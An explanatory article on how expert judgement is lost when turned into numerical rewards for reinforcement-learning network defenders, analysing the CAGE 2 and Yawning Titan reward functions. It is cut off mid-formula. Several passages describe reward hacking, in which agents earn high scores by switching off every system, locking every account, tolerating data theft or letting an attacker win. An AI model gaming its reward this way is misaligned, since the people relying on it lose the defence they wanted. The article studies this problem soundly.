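# Misalignment between expert judgement and numerical rewards in reinforcement learning

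## Reinforcement learning and simulated network defence

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn higher scores. Designers therefore have to express what they want as numbers, but much of it comes from experts who do not think in numbers.

A security expert defending a computer network knows that wiping and rebuilding an infected machine removes the intruder, but also that nobody can use the machine in the meantime. The expert might advise rebuilding only when necessary. The designer of the reward function turns that advice into a number. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes a widely used simulator in which the defending program loses one point for every rebuild because rebuilding disrupts ordinary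 users.

Training uses only the −1, without the expert's reason for it, and adds it to the other rewards the designer has set. Whether a rebuild improves the total score then depends on how many points are lost for each step a machine stays infected, how many steps the infection lasts, and how heavily later points count. When the option with the higher score differs from the one the expert would choose, training favours the higher score. The program may therefore score well while defending the network in a way the expert would never have approved.

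### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that in network defence the environment includes the attacker and ordinary users as well as the machines. At each time step the environment is in some state, which covers the full condition of every machine, including whatever the attacker secretly controls. The agent usually sees only part of the state, called its observation. It then picks an action from a fixed list, the environment moves to a new state, and a rule called the reward function produces a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, for instance after 100 steps.

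Researchers model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. When the agent cannot see the whole state, as is almost always the case in network defence, a partially observable version of the model adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each.

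The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards possibly discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here r is the reward at a given step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) train defenders with γ = 0.99 on episodes of 100 steps. At the first step, the last reward of such an episode counts for about 37% of its full value, whereas with γ = 0.9 it would count for almost nothing. The discount factor matters for the −1 on a rebuild because the penalty comes at once, while the benefit, a machine free of intruders, is spread over the steps that follow.

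### The goal and its numerical stand-in

The reward function is the only specification of the goal that the agent receives. The true objective is what the designer or operator wants, whether or not the reward expresses it. For network defence, Hicks and colleagues describe the usual objective as keeping the system available to its users while preventing the attacker from taking control of its machines.

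A reward for defending a network can easily leave out the need to keep its systems running. A joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems, and which succeeds by switching them all off. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) penalises defensive actions to rule out solutions of this sort, such as disconnecting every machine from the network, though it adds that disconnection is sometimes the best option in a hostile enough environment. Experts therefore have a good reason to attach numbers to actions. An action penalty is a negative reward for doing something, such as rebuilding a machine, and a state penalty is a negative reward for a condition, such as a machine being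 under the attacker's control.

A dense reward gives informative numbers for many different states and actions. A sparse reward is non-zero only in a few states, for example when the whole network is clean. "Sparse" refers to how few situations earn a reward, not how often the reward arrives, so a defender that keeps the network clean would collect this sparse reward at every step. Usage in the literature is inconsistent. In 2023 Bates and colleagues called the penalties of their simulator sparse because they arrive only when something goes wrong. In 2026 the same three researchers classed that simulator's standard reward as dense, which fits better because the reward penalises many different conditions and also an action.

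Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning but are not part of the true objective, such as a small bonus for scanning the network regularly. Shaping can speed up training, but it can also draw the agent towards the bonus and away from the task. However, one mathematically restricted form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

Reward hacking is behaviour that collects a high reward without achieving the goal. It often points to a misspecified reward, meaning a reward function whose best policy is not the one the designer wants. In a learning failure, by contrast, training does not find the best policy under the reward in use.

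These two faults can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a trained defender hardly ever rebuilds a machine. The −1 may be so large relative to the penalty for an infection that leaving the intruder alone gives the highest return. More training would then only make the defender better at neglecting the machine, and the designer has to change the number. Alternatively, prompt rebuilding may score higher, but the agent was penalised for many badly timed rebuilds early in training and drifted away from the action before it had learned when rebuilding helps. In that case the reward sets an acceptable goal and the problem is in the learning. Telling the two faults apart requires knowing roughly what the best policy under the reward would do, and for a network of any size nobody can work that out just by reading the reward function.

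### Autonomous cyber defence

Most of the evidence on these faults comes from agents that defend simulated networks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute define autonomous cyber defence as systems that can harden a network, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them "without direct human tasking". Such systems are appealing because they could respond faster than people. Automated detection is already common, but people still choose most of the responses, and some attacks do their damage before anyone has chosen one. The two institutions had found no such system in operational use when their report appeared, around 2023.

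Researchers have settled on a narrower version of the problem, in which a blue agent defends a small network against a red agent that attacks it. The red agent usually follows a fixed script, and each agent acts once per step. Some simulators add green agents to represent ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues warn that without green agents, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

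Researchers train agents in simulators, which they call gyms, because an agent learns by making many mistakes, and these would disrupt a working network. In the 2026 experiments of Bates and colleagues, each agent trained for between half a million and 2.5 million steps. But simulators differ from real networks, so an agent can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably outside it. Hicks and colleagues mention one British programme that tried to move an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. It had some success after a significant engineering effort.

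### CAGE 2

The most common test bed is CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions whose name stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. It runs on CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Its makers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, present it as the network of a factory. There are 13 machines, or hosts, in three subnets:

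- The user subnet has five hosts, none of them critical.
- The enterprise subnet has three servers, and a further host from which the defender works.
- The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends.

Firewalls block any direct route from the user subnet to the operational one, so the attacker has to pass through the enterprise servers.

An attack on a host follows a fixed order of steps. The attacker discovers which hosts exist on a subnet, finds out which services a host runs, and exploits a weakness in one of them. This normally gives limited access. Privilege escalation then turns this into root access, meaning full control, and always works unless the defender has evicted the attacker first. An attacker with root access on the operational server can disrupt it, an action called "impact", which is the worst outcome in the scenario.

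The defender can do nothing for a step, or choose among the following.

| Defender's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for signs of activity |
| Analyse | Examines one host in depth |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service on a host; any attempt to exploit it fails at once and can reveal the attacker |
| Remove | Evicts an attacker that has exploited a host but has no root access yet; otherwise fails |
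| Restore | Returns a host to its initial state, evicting even an attacker with root access, and interrupts its service |

The defender has 145 choices at each step, counting every combination of action, host and decoy type. The expert's judgement applies to the choice between remove and restore. Remove is the milder remedy, but it works only in the short interval before escalation. After that, the defender is left with restore, which also disrupts the host's operation, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025).

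The defender has to base this choice on an observation of only 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four indicate whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the host, and the other two give the attacker's apparent level of access.

CAGE 2 has three scripted attackers. B-line knows the network layout in advance and takes close to the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the layout and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise a quiet network. Every episode starts with the attacker in full control of one user host, User 0, and the defender cannot remove it from there. The best a defender can do is therefore to confine the attacker to that machine. The competition ranked defenders by the plain sum of rewards over episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

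Some accounts of CybORG, including the 2023 paper by Bates and colleagues, describe it as a simulator paired with an emulator that runs real virtual machines. However, only the simulator is public, and CybORG's developers have confirmed that work on the emulator has stopped, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024).

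The public code also had faults. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that some decoys did not work as labelled and that observations sometimes missed an exploit. Only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a lost host, so agents trained on the original code did not always receive the rewards that the written rule prescribed. Emerson and colleagues released a repaired version along with MiniCAGE, a lightweight reimplementation that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when it simulates many networks in parallel. To compare MiniCAGE with the original, they ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both, for 500 episodes each, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly.

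### Yawning Titan

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory developed Yawning Titan, which leaves out nearly all of this detail. It represents a network as a graph, in which nodes are machines and edges are the connections between them. It has no operating systems, passwords or named services. Each node has a vulnerability score and two markers, one for whether it is isolated and one for whether the attacker holds it. The defender may not be able to see the second marker. Andrew and colleagues wanted a model that researchers could set up and reconfigure quickly, and accepted the loss of realism.

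Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill s and the node's vulnerability v, through an attack score:

$$\text{attack score} = \frac{100\,s^2}{s + (1 - v)}$$

The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 100, and the attack succeeds if its score is at least that number. An attacker with skill 0.5 facing a node of vulnerability 0.5 scores 25, so the attack succeeds a quarter of the time. If both values are 1, the score is 100 and the attack always succeeds.

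Bates and colleagues chose that harshest case for their 2026 experiments. They arranged 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes in a line, with one fixed entry node. Their attacker attacks on 90% of steps and does nothing on the rest. It can spread only from a node it already holds, so an intrusion that the defender stops near the entry never reaches the nodes beyond. *Less is more?* (2025) sets out the same rule for a line of this kind. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version can also place a decoy. In the standard order of play, the attacker moves first, the defender responds, and the simulator then computes the reward.

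All the machines in the line are worth the same, and there is no server at the end of it. This is a crude model of a real network, but it is simple enough that, when the order of play is fixed, researchers can work out the best achievable result analytically and see when training has fallen short of it. They can't do this as easily in CAGE 2.

### The learning algorithms

Two algorithms produced most of the agents in these studies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It limits each adjustment by removing any gain from moving an action's probability too far from its previous value, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead estimates the return from each available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Both algorithms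 learn from the reward alone and cannot check it against the true objective. Hicks and colleagues doubt that the choice between such algorithms is the field's main obstacle. They think the harder problem is how to formulate network defence as a learning task, which includes choosing the reward values.

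## From an expert's judgement to a number

Designers convert an expert's advice into a reward value in several stages, which they seldom write down. The expert makes judgements in words, such as "restoring a machine is disruptive" or "the operational server matters most". The designer then ranks the events involved from bad to worst, assigns each one a number, and adds the numbers into a single reward for each time step. Each stage can lose some of what the expert knew.

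### From words to a sum

When an expert's judgement is turned into a number, the conditions attached to it are usually lost first. An expert who calls restoring disruptive is thinking of machines that people are using. Restoring an office computer at night disturbs nobody, and restoring a server that the attacker has already stopped interrupts no working service. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) points out that priorities also shift during an attack. A defender that leaves a compromised machine running for the sake of its users may be exposing data in the meantime. A ranking such as "restoring is worse than waiting" cannot express these conditions or changes in priority.

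A designer can keep the conditions, because a reward can depend on the state as well as the action. The fourth competition in the CAGE series keeps some of them. Under the rules in *cage challenge 4*, the defenders lose points when a simulated user cannot work, for instance because a defender is restoring that user's machine. They lose more if the user belongs to a critical part of the network whose mission is active. The defenders should therefore lose no points for a restore that inconveniences nobody, but checking whether it does requires simulating the users.

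The expert also knows the order in which an attack proceeds. The developers' guide to *cyborg_plus_plus*, the Alan Turing Institute's repaired version of CAGE 2, describes the path. The attacker moves from User 1 or User 2 to the server Enterprise 1, or from User 3 or User 4 to Enterprise 0. Both servers lead to Enterprise 2, which gives access to the operational server. An infected office computer is bad largely because of where the attacker can go from it, and a ranked list of bad conditions leaves out the path between them.

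Timing is a similar problem. Hicks and colleagues note that restoring a service or isolating a machine can take seconds or many minutes on a real network, while reinforcement learning normally gives every step the same weight. In CAGE 2, a restore interrupts service for one step. The attacker and defender also choose their actions at the same time, and the simulator applies fixed priorities when the two conflict. According to the guide, if the attacker exploits a machine in the same step that the defender restores it, the exploit takes priority, so the defender receives the penalty for restoring and still has an intruder.

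A ranking also doesn't determine how large the penalties should be. Suppose the expert says that an attacker on an office computer is bad, an attacker on a server is worse, and a disrupted operational server is worst. Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 points respect that order, and so do penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10. On the first scale, one step with a disrupted operational server counts as much as three steps with an attacker on an office computer, and on the second as much as a hundred. This ratio is the implied exchange rate, the amount of one harm that the reward function treats as equal to one unit of another. Training depends on it, but the expert never stated it. To learn it, the designer would have to ask a different question, such as how many hours without an office computer the expert would accept to prevent an hour's stoppage at the factory.

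Bates and colleagues acknowledge making this jump themselves. When they added a decoy action to Yawning Titan for their 2026 experiments, they set its penalty at 0.25 and the penalty for restoring at 0.5. They reasoned that rebuilding a whole machine must be more disruptive than briefly disturbing one service on it. That reasoning supports a larger penalty for restoring, but not one exactly twice as large, and they call the decoy's penalty arbitrary.

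Summing the terms introduces further assumptions. In a plain sum, each term counts the same regardless of the others, so losing a second server adds the same penalty as losing the first. An expert might disagree if the second server held the backups. The total also depends on how long a machine stays compromised, which an expert comparing "a compromised machine" with "a restore" has probably not specified.

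### The CAGE 2 penalties

The reward in CAGE 2 shows the result of all these stages. Kiely and colleagues penalise the defender for each machine on which the attacker has root access, for each use of the "costly" restore action, and for any disruption of the operational server. At every step the reward is

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,i$$

Here h is the number of user and operational hosts the attacker controls, and s is the number of servers it controls. The term b equals 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and i equals 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Subtracting 1 from h cancels the penalty for User 0, which the attacker always controls. A defender therefore gets the highest possible reward, zero, if it confines the attacker to User 0 and never restores a machine.

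The guide gives the same values by type of machine.

| Event or condition | Reward | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user host (other than User 0) | −0.1 | Every step |
| Attacker controls an operational host | −0.1 | Every step |
| Attacker controls an enterprise server | −1 | Every step |
| Attacker controls the operational server | −1 | Every step |
| Defender restores any machine | −1 | Each restore |
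| Attacker disrupts the operational server (impact) | −10 | Every step until the defender restores it |

Suppose the attacker holds User 0, one other user host and one enterprise server, and the defender spends the step restoring a different machine. The reward is −0.1 for the other user host, −1 for the server and −1 for the restore, or −2.1 in total.

The organisers' formula and the guide agree on every number but differ slightly on when two of them apply. Kiely and colleagues tie the penalties for lost machines to root access, whereas the guide refers more loosely to exploited hosts. For impact, the formula applies the −10 in a step in which the attacker carries out the disruption, but the Alan Turing Institute found that the code keeps applying it until the defender restores the server, even if the attacker does nothing more. One act of disruption left unrepaired for ten steps would lose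 the defender 10 points under the formula and 100 under the code. The guide suggests that the scripted attackers repeat the action anyway, which would hide the difference in ordinary use, but a designer who introduced a new attacker could easily miscalculate the penalty.

The original code did not reliably apply the written rule until Emerson and colleagues fixed it, so a rule that carefully translates an expert's judgement can still be programmed incorrectly.

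Kiely and colleagues explain why each term is in the formula, but not how they chose its size. The values 0.1, 1 and 10 look like a ranking in which each level is ten times the one below. The restore penalty is the same for an office computer as for the server that runs the factory.

### The Yawning Titan rewards

Yawning Titan's default reward function assigns numbers to a wider range of actions. Bates and colleagues published the following values, which they took from the simulator's public code.

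| Action or condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Isolate a node from the network | −10 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 |
| Restore a node | −1 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 |
| Make a node safe | −0.5 |
| Scan the network | 0 |
| Reconnect a node | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| More than 30% of nodes compromised | −1 for each compromised node |
| Vulnerability reduced | +4 × the reduction |

Under the last few rows, compromised nodes carry no penalty until they make up more than 30% of the network. In a network of ten nodes, the attacker can therefore hold three without penalty to the defender. If the attacker spreads no further, a defender that does nothing earns +0.5 at every step, or 50 points over 100 steps before discounting. Restoring one of the three nodes would reduce its reward by a point. If the attacker takes a fourth node, the penalty applies to all four, and the reward for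 doing nothing drops from +0.5 to −3.5. In a network of 50 nodes, up to 15 can be compromised without penalty.

The judgement behind this reward is probably that a few infected machines are tolerable but an outbreak is not. However, the reward function gives no penalty for up to three infected nodes and then drops sharply at the fourth, even though the situation worsens gradually as infections spread.

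Bates and colleagues left some rewards with detailed conditions out of their published table. The idling example holds for the published terms alone, and the omitted ones might change it. The simulator's documentation, *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* from its developer, Dstl, names the default function "standard_rewards". It also lists settings for rewards at the end of an episode, one for losing and one for lasting to the final step, but both are zero by default and would not change the example. The values for individual actions come from the transcription by Bates and colleagues, who call them arbitrary and found no clear justification for their sizes.

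Other designers have put very different numbers on the same judgement. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) extends CAGE 2 with an action that unplugs a machine from the network. It too penalises the disruption this causes, by an amount that depends on the machine's priority: −0.2 for a user host, −0.4 for an enterprise host and −0.5 for an operational host. Yawning Titan penalises isolation ten times as heavily as a restore, whereas these isolation penalties are at most half of CAGE 2's 1-point restore penalty, so the two designs rank the actions in opposite order.

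Penalties for deceptive actions are no more consistent. Adding a deceptive node carries eight times the penalty of a restore in the Yawning Titan defaults, while a decoy carries half the penalty of a restore in the version by Bates and colleagues and none in CAGE 2. Setting up a whole fake machine takes more work than adding a fake service to an existing one, which could explain some of the spread, but hardly a range from zero to eight times the restore penalty.

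A change of scale cannot settle such disagreements. Tholl and colleagues also convert the CAGE 2 reward r so that it falls roughly between −2.5 and +2.5:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 5 \cdot \frac{r + 13.1}{13.1} - 2.5$$

The figure 13.1 comes from the worst single-step reward, −13.1, that a randomly acting defender received in 100,000 steps. The formula multiplies every penalty by about 0.38 and adds 2.5 to the reward at each step. In episodes of fixed length, neither change affects which policy is best, because every penalty keeps its size relative to the others. Tholl and colleagues made these changes to give the agent a clearer signal to learn from. An expert still has to decide separately whether isolating a machine should carry a larger penalty than restoring it.

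### Real costs and behavioural hints

Some of these numbers stand for real harm, such as the service users lose when the defender restores or isolates a machine. The designer may have given such harm the wrong weight, but can check the weight against facts such as how long the machine is down and how many people need it.

Other numbers are hints about how to behave, a form of reward shaping. The clearest case is Yawning Titan's +0.5 for doing nothing. Doing nothing does not in itself improve the network, and any benefit to users is already counted because the defender avoids the penalties for disruptive actions. The bonus for reducing vulnerability is similar. A less vulnerable machine is valuable only if fewer attacks succeed, and the reward function already penalises successful attacks once they pass the threshold. Such hints are common. Hicks and colleagues' example of a typical reward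 for network defence includes +0.1 for making no intervention, alongside −2 for a compromised host and −1 for a restore.

A hint has no correct weight because it doesn't measure anything people want for its own sake. The only useful test is whether it helps the agent learn without changing which policy is best. Bates and colleagues changed the value for doing nothing from +0.5 to −0.1 in the complex reward they modelled on Yawning Titan and similar simulators. The term then slightly discouraged waiting instead of encouraging it, but nobody using the network would notice which sign was used.

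They also dropped the 30% threshold and penalised every compromised node, to represent the spirit of such rewards "charitably" and not dwell on specific flaws. Their Yawning Titan experiments therefore tested a more sensible reward than the simulator's default.

A single penalty can reflect both the harm an action does and advice about when to use it. "Rebuild only when necessary" refers to a real disruption, but it is also advice to try something milder first. If the −1 for restoring a machine in CAGE 2 measures only the disruption, a defender that often restores machines nobody needs may be doing its job well. If the organisers set the penalty high to discourage restoring in general, it overstates the disruption. Anyone who later wants to correct the number needs to know which they intended, but cannot tell from the number alone.

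The penalties for compromised machines are also ambiguous. According to the guide, they come from a setting called "ConfidentialityValue", which suggests they measure the harm of exposing what is on each machine. A designer could equally read them as warnings about how close the attacker is to the operational server. Much of the criticism of the CAGE 2 reward depends on which reading is right.

### Four sources of bias in the CAGE 2 reward

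Bates and colleagues identify four features of the CAGE 2 reward that could steer a defender towards a poor policy.

1. All user hosts carry the same penalty, although some are easier to attack than others, and the same is true of the enterprise servers. Emerson and colleagues list two exploits that an attacker can try on User 1 and five on User 4. Among the enterprise servers, Enterprise 2 is the one next to the operational server, but losing it costs no more than losing the others.
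2. Losing the operational server costs −1, the same as losing an enterprise server. An attacker who controls the operational server needs only one more action to cause the −10.
3. Losing an operational host costs −0.1, the same as losing a user host, although it leaves the attacker fewer steps from the operational server. The B-line attacker never touches these hosts, so training against it would not expose the problem. An attacker that used this route would.
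4. Restoring any machine costs −1, which equals one step with a compromised server or ten steps with a compromised user host. This favours restoring servers and leaving user hosts alone, and the defenders they trained did lean that way. But the attacker has to pass through a user host to reach anything else.

A fair objection to the first three is that a reward does not have to account for future danger, because the return already includes later penalties. If losing the operational server usually leads to impact, a well-trained defender will learn to avoid losing it, whether the immediate penalty is 1 point or 5. Equal penalties would then be correct if the data on the two servers were equally sensitive. Raising the penalty for the operational server to reflect what might happen next would count the same harm twice.

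This works for an ideal learner, but an actual defender has limited training, usually against one or two scripted attackers, and may never learn what a particular loss leads to. Misleading immediate penalties can then cause mistakes that more experience would have corrected. The first three features are therefore mostly a learning problem. They misrepresent the goal only if losing some machines really matters more than losing others.

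The fourth feature is harder to justify. It weighs the disruption caused by a restore against harm at a fixed rate, and training will not correct that rate if it is wrong. The strength of this objection depends on how much disruption a restore causes, which CAGE 2 does not measure. Bates and colleagues compared whole reward functions rather than varying the four features one at a time, so their experiments cannot show how much each feature contributes.

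### How common the problem is

The best available survey, *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), reviews papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security problems in general. Searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 distinct papers. Limiting these to papers from highly ranked venues or with more than ten citations a year left 363. Further checks on topic, language and length reduced the number to 66, seven of which concerned autonomous cyber defence.

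Two reviewers independently checked each paper for eleven methodological faults and marked each fault as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the marks. They settled the rest by discussion and chose the milder mark when the evidence was unclear, so the results probably understate the faults.

McFadden and colleagues found incorrect modelling in 17 of the 66 papers they reviewed (25.8%) and minor modelling errors in another 6 (9.1%). This category covers any mismatch between the security task and the decision problem the agent faces. They give the hypothetical example of a defender that locks every account on a network because its reward is misaligned. Such a defender could collect a high reward and be of no practical use, so such errors are hard to spot from the scores. Most of the errors they found, however, concerned how papers represented states and the transitions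 between them. The 25.8% therefore includes other modelling errors, and the review does not separately report the share of papers with a misaligned reward.

Separately, 10 papers (15.2%) did not describe their reward function clearly. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a paper that describes rewards for detecting attacks and penalties for false alarms. Two teams could follow that description and train very different agents, depending on the relative sizes they chose for the rewards and penalties. Readers also cannot check whether the original sizes were reasonable. McFadden and colleagues recommend publishing the full formula with a reason for each component. Neither the CAGE 2 formula nor the Yawning Titan table fully meets this recommendation, since both give values without explaining their sizes.

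### Advice on justifying rewards

Practitioners have reached similar conclusions. In November 2025, Hicks and colleagues held an online workshop on building training environments for cyber defence with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. The participants wrote answers to set questions before discussing them, and the organisers then looked for recurring concerns and recommendations.

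Under the resulting guidance, before choosing any numbers, designers should specify what the network is for, which machines and data need protection, how available they must be to users, and what counts as success. They should then justify the reward function against that description and document their decisions. They would have to justify a −1 for restoring by referring to actual service requirements, and someone who knew the network could then dispute that reasoning.

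Designers should also look for equivalences they did not intend. The workshop paper's example is CAGE 2, where the reward gives the same value to restoring a user host and restoring an operational server. The paper's third piece of advice is to simplify the reward. Designers should leave out experts' detailed rules of thumb where possible and ideally make the reward sparse, provided that it expresses the goal and the agent can realistically reach the conditions that earn it. Sparse rewards suit network defence because an episode can start with a clean network, which is already a rewarded state. Hicks and colleagues add that designers have to weigh sparsity against the difficulty of exploring and learning from so few signals.

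The advice on justification and documentation needs no further support, since following it only requires designers to make their reasoning visible. The preference for sparse rewards needs more support than a workshop can give. The workshop paper backs this preference by citing experiments by Bates and colleagues, but Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis also co-wrote the review of 66 papers, so the three publications are not independent.

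## How an agent trades one penalty against another

Because training adds the penalties up, a penalty for restoring a machine doesn't forbid restoring, or even always discourage it. A well-trained agent restores the machine when it expects this to prevent later penalties that add up to more than the penalty for restoring, and otherwise leaves the machine alone.

A penalty could work as a ban only if it exceeded the total loss the agent might avoid by taking the action. In CAGE 2, each step with a disrupted operational server loses the defender 10 points. A defender that could prevent twenty such steps would avoid losing 200 points, so it would still gain by restoring the server if the penalty for doing so were 199 points instead of 1. A rule without exceptions therefore has to be a constraint separate from the summed rewards and penalties.

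### The break-even time for a restore

Suppose an attacker has root access on a user host in CAGE 2 and would simply stay there if left alone. Restoring the host costs 1 point at once and saves 0.1 points for every step the attacker would otherwise have stayed. If the savings start in the same step as the restore, then over n steps they add up to

$$0.1\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = 0.1 \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

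Restoring breaks even when this sum reaches 1. Without discounting, that takes 10 steps. With discounting, solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\bigl(1 - 10\,(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{\ln \gamma}$$

At the discount factor of 0.99 that Bates and colleagues use, restoring a user host breaks even after about 10.5 steps. At 0.9, the avoided penalties approach the 1-point penalty for restoring but never reach it, however long the attacker would have stayed, so restoring a user host never breaks even. An enterprise server loses the defender 1 point per step, so restoring it breaks even after one step at any discount factor.

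| Discount factor | Break-even time, user host | Break-even time, enterprise server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.99 | about 10.5 steps | 1 step |
| 0.95 | about 13.5 steps | 1 step |
| 0.9 | never in finite time | 1 step |

The discount factor changes the implied exchange rates, just as the penalties do. The CAGE 2 competition ranked defenders by an undiscounted sum, and training at 0.99 shifts the break-even time by only half a step from that. A defender trained at 0.9 would learn that a user host is never worth restoring for its own sake, but the competition would score it by a rule under which restoring the host breaks even after ten steps.

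These figures put the reward function in a form that an expert can dispute. By the same reckoning, one restore counts as much as a tenth of a step of disruption at the factory. In the dense reward that Bates and colleagues built for Yawning Titan, a restore costs 0.5 points and a compromised node costs 1 point per step, so a restore pays for itself in half a step. Both rewards express the judgement that restoring is disruptive, yet the break-even time for an ordinary machine is twenty times longer in CAGE 2. (The same arithmetic, applied to autonomous driving, gives the collision risk at which a reward function ranks a risky trip level with a safe one.)

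### Counting the later danger

Attackers usually come back and try to go further. If the attacker would retake the user host after five steps, restoring it avoids only 0.5 points of penalties but incurs a penalty of 1. To be worthwhile, the restore must prevent at least another 0.5 points of penalties elsewhere. At 10 points per impact, preventing an average of one impact for every twenty restores would be enough. It would also be enough if each restore removed a 10% chance of losing a server for five steps.

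Discounting raises the number of expected impacts a restore must prevent to be worthwhile, because the impact penalty comes later than the restore penalty. If the impact would come 20 steps later, a restore has to prevent about 0.06 expected impacts at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9, it has to prevent about 0.49, or nearly one impact for every two restores of the user host.

A perfect planner would count these later penalties, as it would the penalties for lost machines, so a poor exchange rate need not produce a poor policy. For example, an attacker might need five steps to retake any machine it has lost, and a defender might restore a machine as soon as the attacker gains root access. If the defender stops the attacker at the user host, it loses 1 point every five steps for one restore. If it gives up the user host and stops the attacker at the enterprise server instead, it loses the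 same 1 point for the restore and another 0.5 for five steps with an intruder on the user host. The early defence loses fewer points because it avoids the later restore of the server, even though restoring the user host looked like a bad trade when considered alone.

This example makes the CAGE 2 reward look better than the actual scenario does. There, the attacker can take several user hosts and the defender has only one action per step, so the defender may be unable to hold them all. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best policy under the standard reward may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker "stuck" close to the operational server, which they consider untenable in a real network. They also offer a more ordinary explanation for their results, that some of their agents had not explored enough, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

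Foresight also can't help when there is no later penalty to foresee. Suppose an intruder copies files from one office computer for nine steps and then leaves. The defender loses 0.9 points, but would have lost 1 point by restoring the computer at the start. The best policy under the reward is therefore to allow the theft, though an expert who knew what was in the files might be appalled. More training would only reinforce this policy, because the mistake is in the relative sizes of the penalties.

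### The end of the episode

Restoring a host incurs the same penalty at any point in an episode, but it prevents further penalties only until the episode ends. When fewer than ten steps remain, restoring a user host therefore incurs a larger penalty than it can prevent. This applies to the last nine steps of every episode, which make up 9% of the competition's 100-step episodes and 30% of its 30-step ones.

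The attacker also runs out of time. From a user host, it normally needs ten actions, three on each of three servers and one more to disrupt the last. It needs fewer if an exploit gives root access immediately, but Kiely and colleagues describe the chance of that as small. The threat of impact from a user host therefore mostly disappears in the closing steps, although the attacker may still have time to take an enterprise server. In the last step, restoring an enterprise server gains nothing overall, and the clearest reason left to restore anything is to end a disruption of the operational server.

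A real network does not stop after a fixed number of steps, so this incentive to neglect problems near the end of an episode exists only in the simulator. Its effect on a trained defender depends on what the defender can observe. The CAGE 2 observation contains no clock, so a defender without memory cannot limit its neglect to the final steps. Training instead spreads the effect over the whole episode, making every restore look slightly less worthwhile than it would be on a network that keeps running.

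### Scaling and constants

Some changes to a reward function leave these trades exactly as they were, as with the rescaled CAGE 2 reward of Tholl and colleagues. If a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number a and then adds a constant b at each step, the return G over an episode of T steps becomes

$$G' = a\,G + b \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term stretches all returns alike, and the second is the same for every policy as long as T is fixed.

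Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy if the agent can influence when the episode ends. Suppose that episodes stopped as soon as the attacker disrupted the operational server, and the designer subtracted 1 point from the reward at every step. The agent would lose about 11 points by giving in at once and at least 50 by holding out for another 50 steps, so its best policy would be to let the attacker win.

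Changing a reward can make the best policy harder to find, even if that policy stays the same. On a ten-node line network in Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues started with a reward of 1 for a clean network and 0 otherwise, then added one of five constants, including zero, to both values. The constant significantly affected performance at first, because their PPO software applied one shared limit to its updates of the policy and of the estimated returns, and a shifted reward made the errors in those estimates large. After they separated the two updates and adjusted some settings, 249 of 250 runs reached the best score in the two-action version with a fixed order of play.

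### Potential-based shaping

Scaling and constants add no information. Designers who want to pass on an expert's hints need extra rewards that vary with the situation, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when such rewards are safe. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

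$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

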